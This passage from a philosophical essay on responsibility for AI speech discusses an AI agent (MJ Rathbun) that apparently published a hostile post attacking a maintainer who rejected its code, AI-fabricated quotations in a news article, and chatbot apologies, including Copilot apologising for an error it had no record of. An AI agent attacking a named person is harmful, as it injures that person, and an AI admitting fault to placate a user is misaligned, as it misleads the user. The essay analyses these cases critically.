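| The operator told the agent to write the post, or saw it coming and approved. | 20% | The operator's |
| A person wrote the post, or prompted it by hand in a chat. | 5% | That person's |

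The agent probably acted on its own, but this is unproven. The code, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts followed one another faster than a person could have researched and written them. The operator's own prose is also full of spelling mistakes and reads quite differently from the posts. However, outsiders have seen logs only of the activity on GitHub, the operator could have sent the agent messages throughout, and the personality file could be an invention.

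If the operator's account is true, the operator was at least negligent before the post appeared. Giving a combative personality to a program that can publish, and telling it not to ask before replying, invites this kind of attack, though perhaps not this exact one. The operator was more at fault afterwards. The agent reported the angry reaction, so the operator knew that something hostile about a named person was online and could have removed it. By the operator's own account, the only response was "you should act more professional", and the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Someone who knowingly leaves up an insult they could remove becomes partly responsible for it, even if they didn't write it.

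The developers are harder to hold responsible. The operator switched between models from several companies, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing, and it isn't known which model wrote the post.

Shambaugh's reaction fits Strawson's distinction. He described watching AI agents get angry as "funny, almost endearing", and told the unknown operator that he wasn't upset. But he also wrote that the appropriate response was terror, because the same method could ruin someone with a secret to hide. Fear is one of the emotions that Strawson's objective stance allows. He explained that he had addressed the agent politely in the thread mostly so that future agents reading the page would learn how to behave. This is closer to managing the agents than to reasoning with someone, since he was leaving text where it would influence other machines.

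People then made an error of their own in covering the affair. Ars Technica withdrew an article about it because it contained quotations made up by an AI, according to the title of 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* confirms that the invented quotations were attributed to Shambaugh. Ars Technica is responsible for them whether or not a machine can have intent, because a publication vouches for the quotations it prints, even if a model or a careless reporter introduced the error.

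### Speech that nobody stands behind

With the blog post there was at least an operator to look for. Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that no human is responsible for some of what chatbots say, even when everyone's identity is known. The idea of a responsibility gap comes from a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. Matthias imagined a lift that learns from traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not predict or control what the lift would do after months of learning, and we don't normally blame people for what they couldn't predict or control.

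Critics reply that such cases are accidents, for which we shouldn't expect to find a culprit. Löhr thinks this reply fails for speech, because speakers have obligations to particular listeners. Someone who makes a promise owes it to the recipient to keep it, and someone who says the bank is open on Sundays owes the listener a true statement. If a chatbot's "I promise" creates no such obligation, it is hard to see how it could be a promise, yet users have no other words for what the chatbot is doing.

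Most philosophers who have written about this treat the chatbot as a proxy for the people behind it, who are responsible for what it says. Philip Nickel calls it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for a promise, and Mitchell Green and Jan Michel assign its speech acts to the engineers. Löhr agrees that this works for purchases. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes the apology. But Löhr also imagines a future version, sold with a warning that it needs about a year to learn its owner's habits. The owner tells it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect. Löhr concludes that Amazon doesn't owe anybody an explanation for this particular failure, because it delivered what it sold, a device that would make mistakes while it learned.

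So either chatbots don't really speak, and we lack the words to describe what they do, or we must widen our notion of responsibility to include some of them. Löhr prefers the second option.

The example excuses Amazon too easily. A company that knows its product will break some promises can choose whether to let it make them, and could have it answer "I'll try" until it is reliable. Amazon might not owe an explanation for the individual oven, but it does owe one for the wording. The lack of other words doesn't prove much either. People have always had to say that a clock "tells" the time, though a clock has no obligation to be right. The proxy view can allow that ordinary verbs fit the chatbot while denying that the usual obligations come with them.

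Insults are a slightly different case because they promise nothing, but they do create an obligation. A colleague who belittles an author owes that author an apology, which nobody else can demand in quite the same way. Löhr accepts that a company will have to apologise when its chatbot produces racist or sexist remarks. It is less clear how a company could apologise for ordinary curtness. It can say that it regrets its product's tone, but it can't take back contempt it never felt for the author. If the chatbot felt none either, there may be nothing to take back, and the supposed gap in responsibility looks more like a case where nobody was wronged than one where somebody was wronged and nobody is responsible.

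In *AI Romance and Misogyny*, Holdier and Weirich try to close the gap by treating the whole service as the speaker. They doubt that a chatbot's individual outputs are generally speech, but they argue that an AI romance service communicates something about women through its design. The user picks the partner's name, looks and character, can never be rejected, and can complain to customer services if the partner fails to please. Because a company chose and sells the features that convey the message, somebody clearly answers for it. The approach suits disrespect that is built into a product, such as a chatbot service designed to humiliate people who ask for refunds. It helps little with one harsh sentence that the designers tried to prevent.

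### Rote apologies

If an author complains about the harsh reply, the chatbot will probably apologise within seconds. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that a chatbot's apology can never be more than a rote one, like a bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold. They contrast this with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, an ideal with twelve features. Among other things, the person apologising gets the facts right, accepts blame for their own wrong, names the principle they broke, feels appropriate sorrow and commits to reform.

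In one of their examples, a user opened a new conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer it gave the other day had cost the user $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" and understood how frustrating it could be, though nothing in the conversation showed that there had been a wrong answer. A person who apologised to everyone who sounded aggrieved might be trying to keep the peace, but we wouldn't take each apology as an admission.

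Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots cannot really apologise. An apology requires a speaker who has attitudes about themselves, whereas a chatbot prints "I" because people wrote "I" in its training text. It also requires a moral agent who can keep up a relationship and change on purpose. Users who pretend that a chatbot has apologised mostly learn fictions about the chatbot, whereas treating its statements as if they were testimony can still direct them to facts about the world.

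Some of this depends on the software of the time. Magnus and colleagues point out that many chatbots lose everything when the user closes the window, which makes reform impossible. Agents with stored notes don't have that limitation. Magnus and colleagues also concede that a better chatbot might apologise only for real mistakes, express more regret for worse ones and credibly signal that it will avoid them in future. Such an apology would be useful even without remorse, because the user could rely on it. But they maintain that the system still would not be taking responsibility.

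MJ Rathbun's apology is a fair test of how much memory adds. The agent apologised to Shambaugh in the thread and in a post, and Shambaugh found no further attacks. The agent may have been obeying an instruction rather than reforming. The original post stayed up after the apology, and in a comment that Shambaugh reports, the agent wrote that its operator had told it to stop wasting time arguing with maintainers. We would want to know whether a person would have stopped without the instruction, and an operator could test this on the agent by deleting the instruction and rejecting another piece of its code.

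Magnus and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Min Kyung Lee and others, who found that a robot's apology for poor service made people judge it more competent and likeable and feel closer to it. People who wanted a relationship with a service responded particularly well to an apology, while those who saw the service in more practical terms preferred compensation. The finding doesn't show that the robot really apologised, but it gives companies a reason to have their products print apologies that cost nothing.

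The contrast between chatbots and people is less clear, however, when a person speaks for an institution. A railway spokesperson may apologise for a cancelled train without feeling sorry or having had any part in the cancellation. Passengers can still treat the apology as the railway's, because the railway can refund them and run the next train on time. A chatbot could likewise deliver a company's apology if the company had agreed to stand behind it. The author who received the harsh reply would then have an apology from a company that could change the product, provided the company could find out that its chatbot had apologised.
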